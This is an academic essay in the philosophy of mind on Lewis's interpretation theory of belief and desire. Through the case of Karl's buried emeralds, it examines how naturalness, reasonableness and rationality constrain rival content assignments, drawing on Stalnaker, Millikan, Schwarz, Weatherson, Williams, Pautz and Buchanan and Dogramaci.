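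On this theory, Karl believes that his emeralds are green if he is in a state he would be in, under optimal conditions, only if they were green. He might form this belief without seeing them, by learning that his neighbour's are green, if something about the local rock makes every emerald in it green. Whether the theory excludes the swapped assignment depends on which conditions count as optimal. Most of us would say that conditions are bad when the neighbour's emeralds are green and Karl's aren't, since his evidence then misleads him. An interpreter who favoured the swapped assignment would say that conditions are optimal in exactly that case. To show she is wrong, Stalnaker would need a standard for misleading evidence, which is hard to separate from a standard for reasonable induction.

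Ruth Millikan appealed to biological function instead. On her account, a frog's visual state represents a fly because the presence of flies explains how such states helped the frog's ancestors eat. More generally, the content of a belief is the condition that explains the past successes of whatever bodily system uses the belief.

Stones that nobody encounters have never affected anyone's success in finding food. As in Williams's reply about metres, we can redefine green* to match green in everything whose colour Karl or his ancestors ever learned, so that natural selection couldn't have favoured either reading over the other. Millikan could insist that the ancestors succeeded because leaves and fruit were green, not because they were green*. That may be true, but the explanation would then depend on green being a more natural property than green*.

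### From belief to partial belief

Karl's attitude to the stones is a credence of 0.9, and Tang argues that neither theory extends to credences. Taken literally, they would imply that under good conditions a person has a credence of 0.01 in rain only if it rains. We could apply them only to credences above some threshold, but then credences of 0.7 and 0.8 in rain would both simply indicate rain, and the theories would not distinguish them.

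Millikan's account has another problem, because it can be sensible to act on the less likely possibility. Suppose there is food either to an animal's right, where it would be worth 10, or to its left, where it would be worth 30. If the animal has a credence of 0.7 that the food is on the right, going right has an expected value of 7 and going left has one of 9. So it goes left, and it eats only if the possibility it thinks more likely is false. With a credence of 0.8, the expected values are 8 for right and 6 for left, so it goes right.

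A natural repair is to add that, under optimal conditions, people's credences match objective probabilities. Tang's counterexample is a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Someone who knows only this should have a credence of 0.5 in heads, but the physical probability of heads is either 0 or 1. Her eyesight, memory and reasoning may all be fine, and her evidence is incomplete but not misleading. The colour of Karl's emeralds is also already settled, so his credence of 0.9 that they are green doesn't match the physical probability.

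The probability of heads given the person's total evidence is 0.5, so matching credences to probabilities given the evidence works for the coin. But the evidence has a probability of 1 given itself, and Tang thinks people whose minds are working properly will usually be less than certain of their evidence. He also considers a requirement that whatever someone believes to degree 0.5 should be true in half of the cases where she is in that state. A coin with two heads lands heads in all of those cases, so a credence of 0.5 in heads would not meet this requirement.

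One could instead explain full beliefs in Stalnaker's or Millikan's way and then derive credences from their relations to full beliefs. This fails for a cautious person who has many credences but is certain of hardly anything. Alternatively, one could add a separate account of credence, such as Lewis's. Tang objects that if Lewis's account succeeds, it also explains full belief, which makes the causal theory redundant.

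This objection applies only if Lewis's account succeeds without help, but fit with behaviour doesn't settle whether Karl's states concern green emeralds or green* ones. A causal theory wouldn't be redundant if it settled what his states are about and his choices settled how confident he is. It would then only have to explain why a state concerns one kind of stone and not the other. Tang's problems about matching numbers wouldn't arise, but the problem of unseen stones would remain.

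### Stalnaker's case against internalism

In his criticism of Lewis, Stalnaker recommends a mixture of this sort. He wants the account of rational agents to include causal relations between whole systems of belief and the believer's surroundings, not a separate causal link between each inner word and the thing it stands for. Like Lewis, he doubts that a theory based on such separate links could work.

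Lewis resisted because he wanted content to be narrow, so that people who are exactly alike inside would have the same beliefs. Stalnaker points out that Lewis's theory doesn't quite deliver this. It makes content depend on what is typical of a kind, so it guarantees the same beliefs only to people who are alike inside, belong to the same kind and live under the same laws of nature. If Karl's beliefs already depend on other people, it is unclear why they shouldn't also depend on his surroundings.

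Lewis also relied on intuitions about imaginary duplicates. Swampman, a creature formed by chance in a swamp and physically identical to some human being, seems to share that person's beliefs although he has no history. Stalnaker thinks we can treat him as one of us by courtesy. If he is thirsty, he wants water and expects to find it in the lake. The beliefs we attribute to him are ordinary ones about the things around us, so the example doesn't show that we need narrow content.

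Stalnaker seems right that Lewis had no good reason to exclude external causes altogether, since Lewis's own principles of fit mention round things in front of the eyes. But admitting external causes does not by itself exclude the emerald swap, because Karl has no causal contact with the colour of the stones. Stalnaker notes that, as Lewis describes folk psychology, people's beliefs are mostly true, their perceptual beliefs concern their surroundings, and their beliefs change with perceptual evidence. The swapped assignment meets the conditions on perception. It conflicts only with the condition that beliefs are mostly true, and only if unseen emeralds are mostly green.

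Suppose the buried emeralds are mostly some other colour, although everyone has only ever seen green ones. A preference for true beliefs would then favour the swapped assignment, on which Karl expects the buried emeralds to be a different colour from those he has seen. Yet Karl and everything that has ever affected him would be the same if the buried emeralds were green. Lewis held that if someone has lived in deceptive conditions, a good interpretation should ascribe false beliefs to him. On that view, the colour Karl expects the buried emeralds to be depends on what it would be reasonable to conclude from the ones he has seen, whatever colour the buried ones are.

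## Ruling out rivals by reasonableness and naturalness

Lewis used his principles of humanity to choose among assignments that fit Karl equally well. These principles favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone with Karl's life. The emeralds Karl has seen were green, so he counts as expecting the buried ones to be green too.

The principles apply mainly to Karl's starting points, which are his basic desires and the credences that fix how he learns from experience. The principles are presumptions that other considerations can override, and Elliott stresses that they rank below fit.

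### Three kinds of limit

Elliott finds three kinds of limit in Lewis's brief remarks. One is on basic desires. Tastes differ, but Lewis thought that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. She may want soup, but her order would make just as much sense if she wanted a saucer of mud and believed that ordering soup would get her one.

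People also find some hypotheses implausible before they have any evidence, and an interpreter should presume that Mary does too. This presumption is a reason not to interpret her as wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is observing it, and believing that the waiter has brought her some. Nothing she sees would count against that belief, because the soup would behave normally while she was looking.

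The remaining limit is on content, and it excludes what Lewis called "gruesome gerrymanders". The word "gruesome" alludes to a puzzle by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Before that date, every observed emerald is both green and grue, yet we conclude that the others are green, not grue. Lewis's example for desire is wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks. If Karl is certain that he was born on a Tuesday, this desire leads to the same choices as wanting a long life.

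Lewis appealed to natural properties to explain what is wrong with such contents. He used "property" for any class of possible things, however miscellaneous, so any two things share infinitely many properties. Only a small minority of these make things resemble each other or give them their causal powers. The perfectly natural ones, such as electric charge, belong to fundamental physics. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to the perfectly natural ones. Green is much less natural than charge, and grue is less natural still. The more natural a property is, the more eligible it is to be what someone thinks about.

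### Which limit excludes which rival

These limits exclude different assignments. Suppose the people on a distant planet are either happy or in torment. Karl will never find out which, thinks the two equally likely, and wants them to be happy. An interpreter can swap the happy worlds with the equivalent worlds where the people are in torment. On the new assignment, Karl's credences are the same, because the two were equally likely, but he wants strangers to suffer. Only a limit on basic desires can exclude this assignment. A limit on plausibility can't, because his beliefs haven't changed, and a limit on content can't, because torment is no less natural than happiness. Schwarz makes a similar point about Mary, since mud is hardly less natural than soup.

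The emerald swap is different because someone might reasonably prefer blue stones to green ones, so Karl's unusual taste isn't enough to rule it out. The way he learns does rule it out, because on the swapped assignment his starting credences make green emeralds next door evidence that his own are not green. If the interpreter describes him as expecting every emerald to be green* (green if he ever learns its colour, and otherwise not green), the limit on content also counts against her description.

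Believing in a void beyond his own life breaks the limit on plausibility, and wanting to be rich only if there is such a void breaks the limit on desires. Naturalness does less to rule out this interpretation of Karl. The idea that everything vanishes when he dies has a simple boundary, and "nothing" is not a gruesome content, although the edge of the void may seem gerrymandered because it has to follow everything he ever perceives and does. Schwarz observes more generally that bizarre beliefs, for example about human history, need not involve very unnatural properties.

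### How addition wins by default

Lewis used a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein to explain how the presumption of naturalness works. Quaddition gives the same results as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds a certain bound. Suppose the bound is higher than any number Karl will ever work with. When he writes 125 as the answer to 68 + 57, what makes it true that he intends to add and not to "quadd"?

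Neither his words nor anything written in his brain settles this, because an interpreter can read both as instructions to quadd. We can't appeal to a disposition to add large numbers either, because he may not have one. If the numbers were a thousand digits long, he might put his homework aside and complain that it was too hard.

Lewis defended what he called the naive solution, on which adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before and quadding them is doing something different. Karl has no intention to treat large numbers differently, so he intends to add. This solution works only if cases of adding really are more alike than cases of quadding, so Lewis needed his distinction between more and less natural properties. Adding is not perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it means doing one thing or another depending on the size of the numbers.

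Karl could still intend to quadd. Lewis imagines someone who decides it would be fun to tease the philosophers by quadding from tomorrow, and explicitly tells himself so. That gives an interpreter a reason to ascribe the less natural intention. Without such a reason, the interpreter should ascribe the more natural one, to add. On Lewis's view, Karl is adding because nothing about him favours either intention, even though that absence had seemed worrying.

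### Why the presumption is not a discovery about people

When an interpreter works out what Karl thinks, she favors natural properties. Lewis denied that this preference relies on a psychological finding that people happen to think mostly about such properties, as they happen to like sugar. To discover that people think about green and not grue, psychologists would first have to know what people think, and they couldn't know that without preferring some contents to others. For the same reason, he denied that an interpreter takes a risk by assuming natural contents without evidence. He also denied that properties are natural because people think about them, since this too assumes that the contents of thought are settled first.

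Lewis took the presumption to be part of what it is for a state to have a content. He compared it with his theory of laws of nature, on which a law is any regularity in the systematic description of the world that best combines simplicity with information. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2005) illustrates the theory with two systems of physics that agree about everything that ever happens. One includes an extra principle about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light, which none ever does. The other is simpler and equally informative about what happens, so the extra principle isn't a law. On Lewis's theory, there is no further fact that it could have described correctly.

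Naturalness matters in both cases because simplicity depends on vocabulary. Lewis showed that we can make any theory as simple as possible by introducing a predicate "F" that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true, since we can then state the whole theory as "everything is F". To prevent this, he compared theories only when their basic terms stood for perfectly natural properties. Likewise, someone who started with "grue" and a companion word for the opposite pattern could define "green" disjunctively, using both words. An objective ranking of properties gives us a reason to count grue, rather than green, as the complicated one.

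The comparison also shows a drawback of Lewis's solution. Someone who believes that laws govern events will think the extra law might hold even though it makes no difference to what happens. Similarly, someone may feel that Karl could be quadding even though nothing about him shows it. Lewis has to reply that nothing would make this true. This reply is more believable for quaddition than for laws, because it is hard to say what a secret intention to quadd would consist in.

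### Do natural properties attract words?

Many philosophers read Lewis as giving naturalness a more direct role, known as reference magnetism, in which a word means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it. "Tiger" means tiger, and not animal that looks like a tiger from a distance, partly because tigers form a more natural class. Drobňák (2017) notes that this reading measures a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in fundamental terms, so it relies heavily on Lewis's metaphysics of properties.

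Passages in *New Work* support this reading. Hilary Putnam had argued that if an interpretation of our words need only make our total theory true, almost any consistent theory will come out true on some interpretation. Lewis replied that some things are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to. He contrasted a cat named Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Unlike the chunk, Bruce has a boundary where the density and chemistry of matter change abruptly.

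But Lewis then said that Putnam's problem leaves out thought, and turned to the interpretation of beliefs and desires. Weatherson therefore thinks naturalness affects the meanings of words only indirectly. It affects what is reasonable to believe, which affects what people believe, which affects what their words mean. On this reading, the popular view is a useful rule of thumb for words like "green", but it isn't Lewis's theory. Schwarz (2013), in *Against magnetism*, agrees that there is no evidence that Lewis ever endorsed magnetism.

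Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagreed, citing a 2001 letter in which Lewis wrote that fairly determinate content "requires reference magnetism". *Lewis on magnetism*, by Schwarz, replies that the letter is compatible with an indirect role for naturalness, though it admits that "reference magnetism" would then be a somewhat misleading label. Schwarz also concedes that a footnote in another of Lewis's papers counts against him, because it describes some things as more eligible to be "referents or objects of thought". The indirect reading still seems better to me as an account of *New Work*, where Lewis explicitly sets language aside to interpret thought. The dispute matters little for Karl's beliefs about emeralds, because Lewis settles those beliefs before the meanings of Karl's words.

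#### Numbers in place of dogs

Williams shows why the difference matters for language. Suppose an interpreter takes "Billy" to refer to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" to refer to Billy. She can keep every sentence's truth value by reinterpreting the predicates to match, much as Lewis's swap offsets changed beliefs with changed desires. Naturalness counts against her interpretation, because defining her new meaning for "runs" seems to require the old definition plus a description of the exchange. Williams adds that this isn't guaranteed, because there might be a shorter way to pick out the same class.

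An interpreter can also build rivals without starting from the ordinary interpretation. For example, if a theory consists only of the claim that some things are dogs and some are not, she can treat it as a theory about the numbers 0 and 1, with "dog" applying only to 0. If our everyday theory of the world requires only finitely many things, she can do the same for all of it by listing the numbers that each word applies to.

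The list would be enormous, but its length wouldn't depend on physics. In a world like ours down to the quarks but with many more layers of structure beneath them, a definition of "dog" in terms of fundamental physics could be longer than the list. Reference magnetism would then imply that the people there, who live as we do, are talking about numbers. This is worse than indeterminacy, because their words would definitely have the wrong meanings.

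Weatherson replies that Lewis's actual theory avoids this result. When O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, Daniels walks to the fridge. This makes sense if Daniels wants beer and now believes that it is there, but not if he has just learned something about numbers. Someone suggested that the walk might itself be a remark about numbers in sign language, so Weatherson chose an example of a response that takes more effort. He and his family packed up and left Lower Manhattan after the mayor of New York announced an evacuation before a hurricane, and nobody would go to that much trouble to make a mathematical remark.

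This is a good defence of Lewis, but it depends on limits other than naturalness. A strange basic desire could make sense of the evacuation, and we reject that explanation because people don't have desires like that.

### Whether naturalness is needed at all

Weatherson separates two kinds of naturalness that Lewis treated as one. Metaphysically natural properties make things resemble each other and figure in laws, while epistemically natural properties are the ones we may reasonably extend from observed cases to unobserved ones. Colours are easy to extend this way, although they play no central role in physics. Being an electron is a highly natural property in the metaphysical sense, but someone who didn't know this could not reasonably infer one electron's mass from another's.

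His best example is the belief about emeralds itself. On Lewis's later view, to believe that all emeralds are green is to believe that one has the property of being in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has this property, so sharing it doesn't make things similar. The corresponding property for grue is no worse in this respect. So if one belief is more reasonable than the other, the reason must be epistemic.

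Weatherson argues that everyone needs epistemic naturalness. Suppose green had no advantage over the property of being green if observed and purple if not. Then the green emeralds we have seen would support the conclusion that unseen ones are purple as strongly as the conclusion that they are green, and we could never learn anything about the unobserved.

This argument seems right, but it makes the limit on content look like part of the limit on plausibility. It also leaves desires unexplained. The rule about Mondays is a strange thing to want, and its strangeness has nothing to do with evidence. One could call this desire unintelligible, like a craving for mud, but then it would fall under the limit on desires, and naturalness would add nothing to the other limits.

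Elliott draws a similar conclusion. He treats naturalness as one factor among several in the principles of humanity, and thinks the attention it receives is mostly a distraction. Schwarz says Lewis could have dropped it without much damage. Wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo is even odder than wanting mud, so a principle that excludes the desire for mud should also exclude the desire for such soup. He also doubts that folk psychology makes fundamental physics the final authority on what people believe and want.

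Elliott and Schwarz are persuasive about which assignments the theory would exclude, but naturalness also helps to explain why the limits favour green over green*. Suppose folk psychology includes the principle that people who have seen only green emeralds expect the rest to be green. People tacitly believe folk psychology, so an interpreter who swaps everyone's beliefs about emeralds can swap their belief in this principle too. She will then say that, according to folk psychology, people expect the rest to be some other colour, and her interpretation will satisfy the principle as she understands it. A defender of the list can insist that the correct principle is about green, and if green is objectively more natural, he can also explain why.

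### One assignment or a narrower range

Even with all three limits in place, an interpreter has some freedom. One earlier rival replaced every credence *c* in green with 0.1 + 0.8*c*. It belongs to a family of assignments that replace *c* with *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*c* and adjust the desirabilities of the stones to match, where *e* is any number from 0 to 1 except 0.5. Setting *e* to 0 gives the original assignment, and setting it to 1 gives the swap. The table gives Karl's credence that his stones are green before and after the geologist's letter about the emeralds next door.

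| *e* | Before the letter | After "green next door" | After "other colours next door" | Desirability of green stones | Desirability of other stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 10.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 11.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 30 | −20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 |

In every row, digging is worth 9 before the letter, about 9.9 after the first report and 1 after the second, so all five assignments fit. The last row is perverse. In the fourth, Karl learns almost nothing from his neighbour's emeralds and cares five times as much about the colour of his own as he does in the first. But the second row is reasonable, because a credence of 0.88 is as sensible as one of 0.90, and caring slightly more about emeralds is not a bizarre desire like craving mud.

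The same happens with things Karl will observe. His credence in rain could be 0.55 instead of 0.5 if everything mattered to him about 22 per cent more in dry weather. That is a little odd, but people's concerns vary with circumstances.

The remedy therefore yields a range of assignments unless the principles of humanity are precise enough to rank one credence above another that differs by 0.02. Lewis gave no sign that they are, and Schwarz points out that Lewis said little about how naturalness constrains credences and desirabilities. The range also has no sharp boundary, since *e* can increase from 0.02 to 0.1 in steps too small to matter.

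Lewis could accept this. Under his rule for ties, there may be no fact about whether Karl's credence in green is 0.88 or 0.90, but Karl definitely thinks green much more likely than not. The principles of humanity still rule out radical indeterminacy, on which there is no fact about whether Karl expects green stones or stones of another colour.

### Whose standards of reasonableness

Lewis described the right attitudes as those that "we would deem reasonable". Schwarz objects that a theory meant to explain content in physical terms can't mention our attitudes, since those have content too. If Karl's beliefs are whatever we would find reasonable for him, the theory would first need to explain the content of our judgments about what is reasonable.

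Schwarz replaces the general principle that people share our basic desires with its instances, such as that people don't have a basic desire for a saucer of mud. These instances don't mention us, so the circularity disappears. We would still list them according to our own views, but we write every theory that way, and that doesn't make the theory about us.

It is harder to say whether the list is too narrow, since someone raised in a very different tradition might find other hypotheses plausible or have other basic aims. Part of the answer is that the limits apply to starting points and let a person's life explain the rest, as when everyone Karl trusted told him that whales are fish. The limits are also loose. They exclude mud, kangaroo soup and torment for its own sake, and no known tradition seems to start from any of these. A list that required Karl to share an interpreter's politics or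 religion would be parochial, but the argument for determinacy doesn't need such a list.

Weatherson suggests that epistemic naturalness might depend on how human beings actually extend properties to new cases. This could make the account circular again. To say that people extend green and not green*, we must already know what they expect of emeralds they will never see, because their behaviour fits both descriptions, as Lewis proved. Weatherson mentions other possibilities that avoid this problem, such as that epistemically natural properties belong to clusters of properties that tend to occur together in nature. Lewis's view also avoids it, because he took naturalness to be independent of what anyone thinks.

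### People who really do reason backwards

Lewis made reasonableness part of what makes an interpretation correct, but he meant to allow that people can be unreasonable, since he took folk psychology to expect only near-enough rationality.

Suppose a fair coin has landed heads ten times in a row, and a gambler therefore has a credence of 0.7 that it will land tails next. An interpreter could instead give him a credence of 0.5 and say that every pound is worth more than twice as much to him if the coin lands tails than if it lands heads. Both interpretations explain his bets. But the gambler's mistake is familiar and the alternative desire is bizarre, so the interpretation with the mistaken belief is more reasonable overall.

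Interpretation is harder when the mistake concerns only what someone never observes. Suppose Nina wants her buried emeralds to be green, as Karl originally does. She has seen only green emeralds, and concludes that hers are probably some other colour. Her credence that they are green is 0.1, so digging is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. Staying indoors is worth 2, so she stays indoors. An interpreter could instead say that Nina is 90 per cent sure her emeralds are green and wants them to be some other colour. Digging would still be worth 1. Wanting emeralds of another colour is less strange than treating green emeralds as evidence that others are not green, so the principles of humanity favour the second assignment, which wrongly describes Nina as reasoning well and having unusual tastes.

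Lewis could reply that Nina might do something to defeat the presumption, like the man who announces that he will quadd. She might say, "I'm sure they aren't green, and I wish they were." But speech is behaviour, and Lewis's proof covers all behaviour. Some assignment on which she believes that the stones are green will therefore fit her words too, perhaps by giving her a basic desire to say false things about emeralds that she will never see. By Lewis's own proof, her words need not make the ordinary interpretation harder to fit to her behaviour, though he writes as if they would. But they can make that interpretation require a stranger desire, until the simplest account of Nina is that she means what she says.

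Lewis's appeal to what is typical of a kind also allows people to have unreasonable beliefs. Suppose a certain brain state typically results from seeing many blue emeralds and leads people to expect more of them. A blow to the head might put Nina in that state even though she has seen only green ones. Because Lewis interprets the kind first, she would then believe that her stones are blue, though her history makes this unreasonable.

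This doesn't help with a whole species whose members normally reason backwards about things they never observe, never talk about those things, and have desires that cancel the effect of this reasoning on their behaviour. On Lewis's view there could be no such species, since its members would count as reasoning well. Anyone who thinks there could be one has to say what would make its members' beliefs backwards, and neither their behaviour nor the causal roles of their states could make them so.

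## Whether standards of rationality can single out one assignment

Lewis said that Karl's attitudes should be reasonable for someone with his life, but he said little about what makes an attitude reasonable. Williams and the philosopher Adam Pautz have each tried to explain this. Both use a demanding notion of rationality, which requires people's beliefs and desires to be consistent and supported by good reasons. If the demands are strict enough, one assignment may meet them better than any other.

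Williams was not always hopeful about this approach. In *The nature of representation interview* (2015), Williams recalls concluding from earlier work that indeterminacy would prevent content from serving the purposes it needs to serve, and that none of the proposed remedies, including Lewis's own, succeeded.

### Reasons as well as consistency

Williams set out a new version of the theory in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). Pautz (2021), in *Book Symposium*, illustrates it with Sally, a distant ancestor of ours who had no language. She sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Williams first uses biological functions to give content to her perceptions and decisions. One of her brain states has the function of occurring in response to round, red things, so it represents that something round and red is there. Another has the function of moving her hand in a certain direction.

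Structural rationality requires only that Sally's attitudes fit her action, which doesn't settle what she believes or wants. She could take the tomato for a chunk of mud and want to eat mud. Substantive rationality also requires her to respond to reasons, and her perception gives her a reason to believe that something round and red is there. The interpretation on which she sees a tomato and wants to eat it therefore meets the standards of rationality better overall.

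Williams also counts some moral demands as demands of rationality. This could exclude the assignment on which Karl wants the people of a distant planet to be in torment. For concepts we use to explain things, such as motion, Williams derives a preference for natural properties from the standards of good explanation. Pautz objects that "plus" and "game" are not explanatory in this way, so it is unclear what would rule out gerrymandered readings of them.

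Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, starts from conscious experience instead of biological function. If Karl seems to see something round and red, he has a reason to believe that something round and red is there. If he is in severe pain, he has a reason to want the pain to stop. On this view, the best interpretations make him as rational as possible, given his experiences and his dispositions to act, and he has the beliefs that all of them assign to him.

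Suppose a rock flies towards Karl and he steps aside. On a perverse interpretation, he believes the rock is moving away from him, wants it to hit him on the head, and thinks that stepping aside will magically make it turn back. This fits his behaviour but, unlike the ordinary interpretation, gives him a belief that contradicts his experience and a desire he has no reason to have.

Pautz accepts that reasons sometimes fail to select one interpretation. In his example, Karl has no language, but a mechanism in his brain makes him wave his arms whenever exactly 167 shells are in front of him. He might believe that there are 167 shells and want to wave at 167, or believe that there are 168 and want to wave at 168. He can see that there are three shells in a small pile, but a large pile doesn't look to him like 167 shells rather than 168. Pautz concludes that Karl has neither belief. This seems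 right, and it shows that a theory of content shouldn't always produce a unique answer.

By starting from experience, Pautz gives up Lewis's aim of explaining everything about Karl's mind in purely physical terms. Pautz thinks the brain determines what Karl experiences, but that we can't explain his being conscious of something in those terms. Experience alone also can't exclude the rival assignments, since they all give Karl the same evidence. To exclude the emerald swap, Pautz needs the further claim that seeing green emeralds gives Karl a reason to expect green ones elsewhere, and not grue ones. The theory therefore depends on facts about what counts as a reason for what.

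### When evidence permits more than one opinion

In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that no theory can work if it takes the correct assignment to be the one that makes Karl most rational overall, both in what he believes given his evidence and in what he does given his beliefs and desires. They ask whether the same evidence can justify more than one opinion. Permissivists say it can. Defenders of uniqueness say a person with a given body of evidence can rationally have only one credence in each proposition.

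Suppose permissivism is true. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry and is about to look for another. His evidence permits him either to believe that the next one will be green or to withhold judgement. Buchanan and Dogramaci assume that if both responses are permitted, both are possible. So there could be a bold Karl who expects a green emerald and a cautious Karl who withholds judgement, with exactly the same evidence.

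If rationality determines what the two Karls believe, something they do, or would do, must make the bold belief more rational for one of them and the cautious attitude more rational for the other. Buchanan and Dogramaci give two reasons to doubt that anything does. They find it intuitively possible for the two Karls to have all the same dispositions to act. They also argue that practical rationality excludes only certain combinations of beliefs and desires, so an interpreter can always pair either opinion about the emerald with desires that make sense of the same behaviour.

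Their example has both Karls searching for the emerald. The bold Karl searches because he loves green emeralds. The cautious Karl also loves blue ones, and thinks this one might be blue. They may even share all their desires. Let a green emerald and a blue emerald each be worth 10 to both of them, and let the search cost 2. If *c* is the credence that the emerald is green, searching has a value of

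10*c* + 10(1 − *c*) − 2 = 8

whatever *c* is. If staying at home is worth 0, both Karls search.

#### Whether the two Karls would always act alike

The bold Karl and the cautious Karl could still act differently in some situations. Suppose a neighbour gives fruit to anyone who shows her a green emerald, and Karl can carry a basket to the quarry in case he gets some. The fruit has a utility of 4 for him, and the pain of the strap on his shoulder has a utility of −3. Taking the basket is therefore a bet on green that requires no language. If the bold Karl has a credence of 0.95 in green, taking it has an expected utility of 0.95 × 4 − 3 = 0.8, so he takes it. If the cautious Karl has a credence of 0.6, the expected utility is 0.6 × 4 − 3 = −0.6, so he leaves it behind.

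Buchanan and Dogramaci allow an interpreter to ask what Karl would do if he saw an ice cream, but not what he would do if he had some quite different set of attitudes, because those attitudes are what the theory is supposed to explain. Seeing the neighbour hand out fruit is the same kind of experience as seeing an ice cream, so the basket is a fair test. Two people with the same desires but different credences in green will choose differently in some bet like this.

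To make the two Karls act alike, then, an interpreter has to change the cautious Karl's desires. She can use the recipe for prizes that are worth more in some states than in others. She multiplies the value to him of everything that happens if the emerald is green by 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.58, and the value of everything that happens if it is blue by 0.05 / 0.4, or 0.125.

| | Credence in green | Value of searching | Value of taking the basket |
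|---|---|---|---|
| Bold Karl | 0.95 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Cautious Karl with the same desires | 0.6 | 8 | −0.6 |
| Cautious Karl with adjusted desires | 0.6 | 8 | 0.8 |

The adjustment shows that Buchanan and Dogramaci are right about combinations of beliefs and desires, but wrong that the two Karls could share all their desires as well as their dispositions. The adjusted desires also have to be odd, since the cautious Karl must care almost 13 times as much about fruit, sore shoulders and everything else if a certain stone turns out to be green.

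Buchanan and Dogramaci argue in a footnote that representation theorems don't help, because none of them assigns Karl unique utilities. This overlooks Savage's theorem, which makes utilities unique apart from the arbitrary choice of unit and zero. The better objection to using the theorem is that it rules out by assumption cases like the adjusted Karl, for whom the same fruit is worth more in one state than in another.

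#### Pain as a fixed point

Pautz's claim about pain limits desire in a way that doesn't depend on what Karl does. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that evidence might permit different strengths of desire to avoid the same pain, and that some creatures never feel pain. Some philosophers would also say that a pain nobody wants to avoid is impossible rather than irrational. Buchanan and Dogramaci's main reply is that Karl's attitudes to pain have nothing to do with his attitudes to the colour of emeralds, and they give the same reply to Williams's moral demands.

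The case of the basket suggests that the main reply is too quick. Pain can help determine what Karl thinks about emeralds without being something he associates with them. If an hour with a sore shoulder must matter to him just as much whatever colour the stone is, and so must a mouthful of fruit, the adjusted desires are ruled out. An interpreter can then learn about his credence from how much discomfort he will accept for a chance of fruit. She doesn't need to know in advance how strongly he dislikes the pain, since she can compare it with other things he wants.

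This works only because Karl will see the emerald, so it doesn't help with the buried emeralds. Karl has the same pains in the worlds that an interpreter swaps, so the original and swapped assignments can agree on how much he minds each pain.

Williams has since added felt pleasures and pains to the account of what gives people their desires, partly to explain how one person can want something more than another does. If such feelings help to determine desire, they may provide evidence about it that behaviour alone does not. A man who cared 13 times as much about everything when a stone was green would presumably feel the difference. But the swapped Karl should be just as pleased as the original Karl when he thinks about his buried stones, since each is confident that they are the colour he wants.

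#### Accepting some indeterminacy

Someone who explains belief in terms of rationality could deny that there are two Karls. If two assignments are equally rational and would lead to the same behaviour after any evidence, there may be no fact about which is correct. Buchanan and Dogramaci don't object to indeterminacy in general, but they think this reply misses the point. If Karl could either believe that the next emerald will be green or withhold judgement, then each is a definite state he could be in. An account on which it is indeterminate which state he is in describes neither possibility.

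This is more serious when the evidence permits a wider range of credences. If it permits only credences in green from 0.88 to 0.90, it hardly matters whether there are two distinct Karls at the ends of the range. If it permits both 0.95 and 0.6, it matters a good deal, because only the Karl with the higher credence is confident that the stones are green. But for stones that Karl will see, a wider gap requires stranger desires to compensate, which strengthens the case for excluding one of the two assignments. Buchanan and Dogramaci's argument is most convincing for the buried stones, because an unusual taste in emeralds can compensate for a large gap there, and no one thinks a taste in gemstones is irrational.

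### When evidence permits only one opinion

Suppose uniqueness is true, so that Karl's evidence justifies exactly one set of credences. An interpreter who wants to make him as rational as possible can give him those credences and then look for desires that make sense of his behaviour. Buchanan and Dogramaci's crucial premise is that, given any rational beliefs and any actions, some rational set of desires would make those actions rational. If so, the best interpretation will always make Karl perfectly rational. But nobody is perfectly rational, so the theory must be wrong.

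If we put no limits on desires, it is easy to prove that some desires make Karl's behavior rational, whatever his credences. Let a world have a desirability of 1 if Karl always behaves there exactly as he is disposed to behave on the evidence he gets, and 0 otherwise. Any departure from his dispositions then has a value of 0, so no alternative can have a higher value than what he actually does. By this method, even a man who burns his savings counts as rational, provided he wants only to behave as he does.

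An interpreter can also replace a mistaken belief with a much more ordinary desire. Suppose Karl always walks round ladders. Walking under one would save him trouble worth 2, and his evidence justifies a credence of only 0.01 that it would bring a misfortune with a disvalue of 50. The expected loss is 0.5, so he ought to walk under it. On the obvious interpretation, he is superstitious and has a credence of 0.1 in the misfortune, so he expects to lose 5. But an interpreter could give him the justified credence and add that he simply dislikes being under ladders, with a disvalue of 3. Walking under one would then have an expected loss of 3.5 and save him only 2, so he is right to go round.

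Disliking ladders isn't irrational, so a theory that makes Karl as rational as possible has to select the second interpretation, and superstition then looks impossible. Pautz says that the best interpretations minimise irrationality but can still attribute some, for example to someone whose mental illness makes his behaviour regularly clash with his experience. Buchanan and Dogramaci's argument shows that this isn't enough without limits on desire, because if a suitable desire is always available, the minimum irrationality is zero.

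#### How many desires are irrational?

Both Lewis and Williams mention the basic desire for a saucer of mud, though Williams leaves it to other philosophers to say whether it is irrational. Buchanan and Dogramaci think no such desire is irrational in itself, setting moral cases aside. They add that a few exceptions wouldn't help, because Karl would still count as almost perfectly rational if he had a bad desire. An account that allows for ordinary human irrationality would need many desires that are irrational whatever else a person believes or does, and they doubt that anyone could list them.

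But a limit on desire can concern the pattern of a person's desires rather than list forbidden objects. One principle might count against caring much more about everything when an unrelated fact is true, and another against wanting only to act as one does. Each would exclude an enormous number of assignments, including the adjusted desires of the cautious Karl. Such principles seem more plausible than a rule about which gemstones to like.

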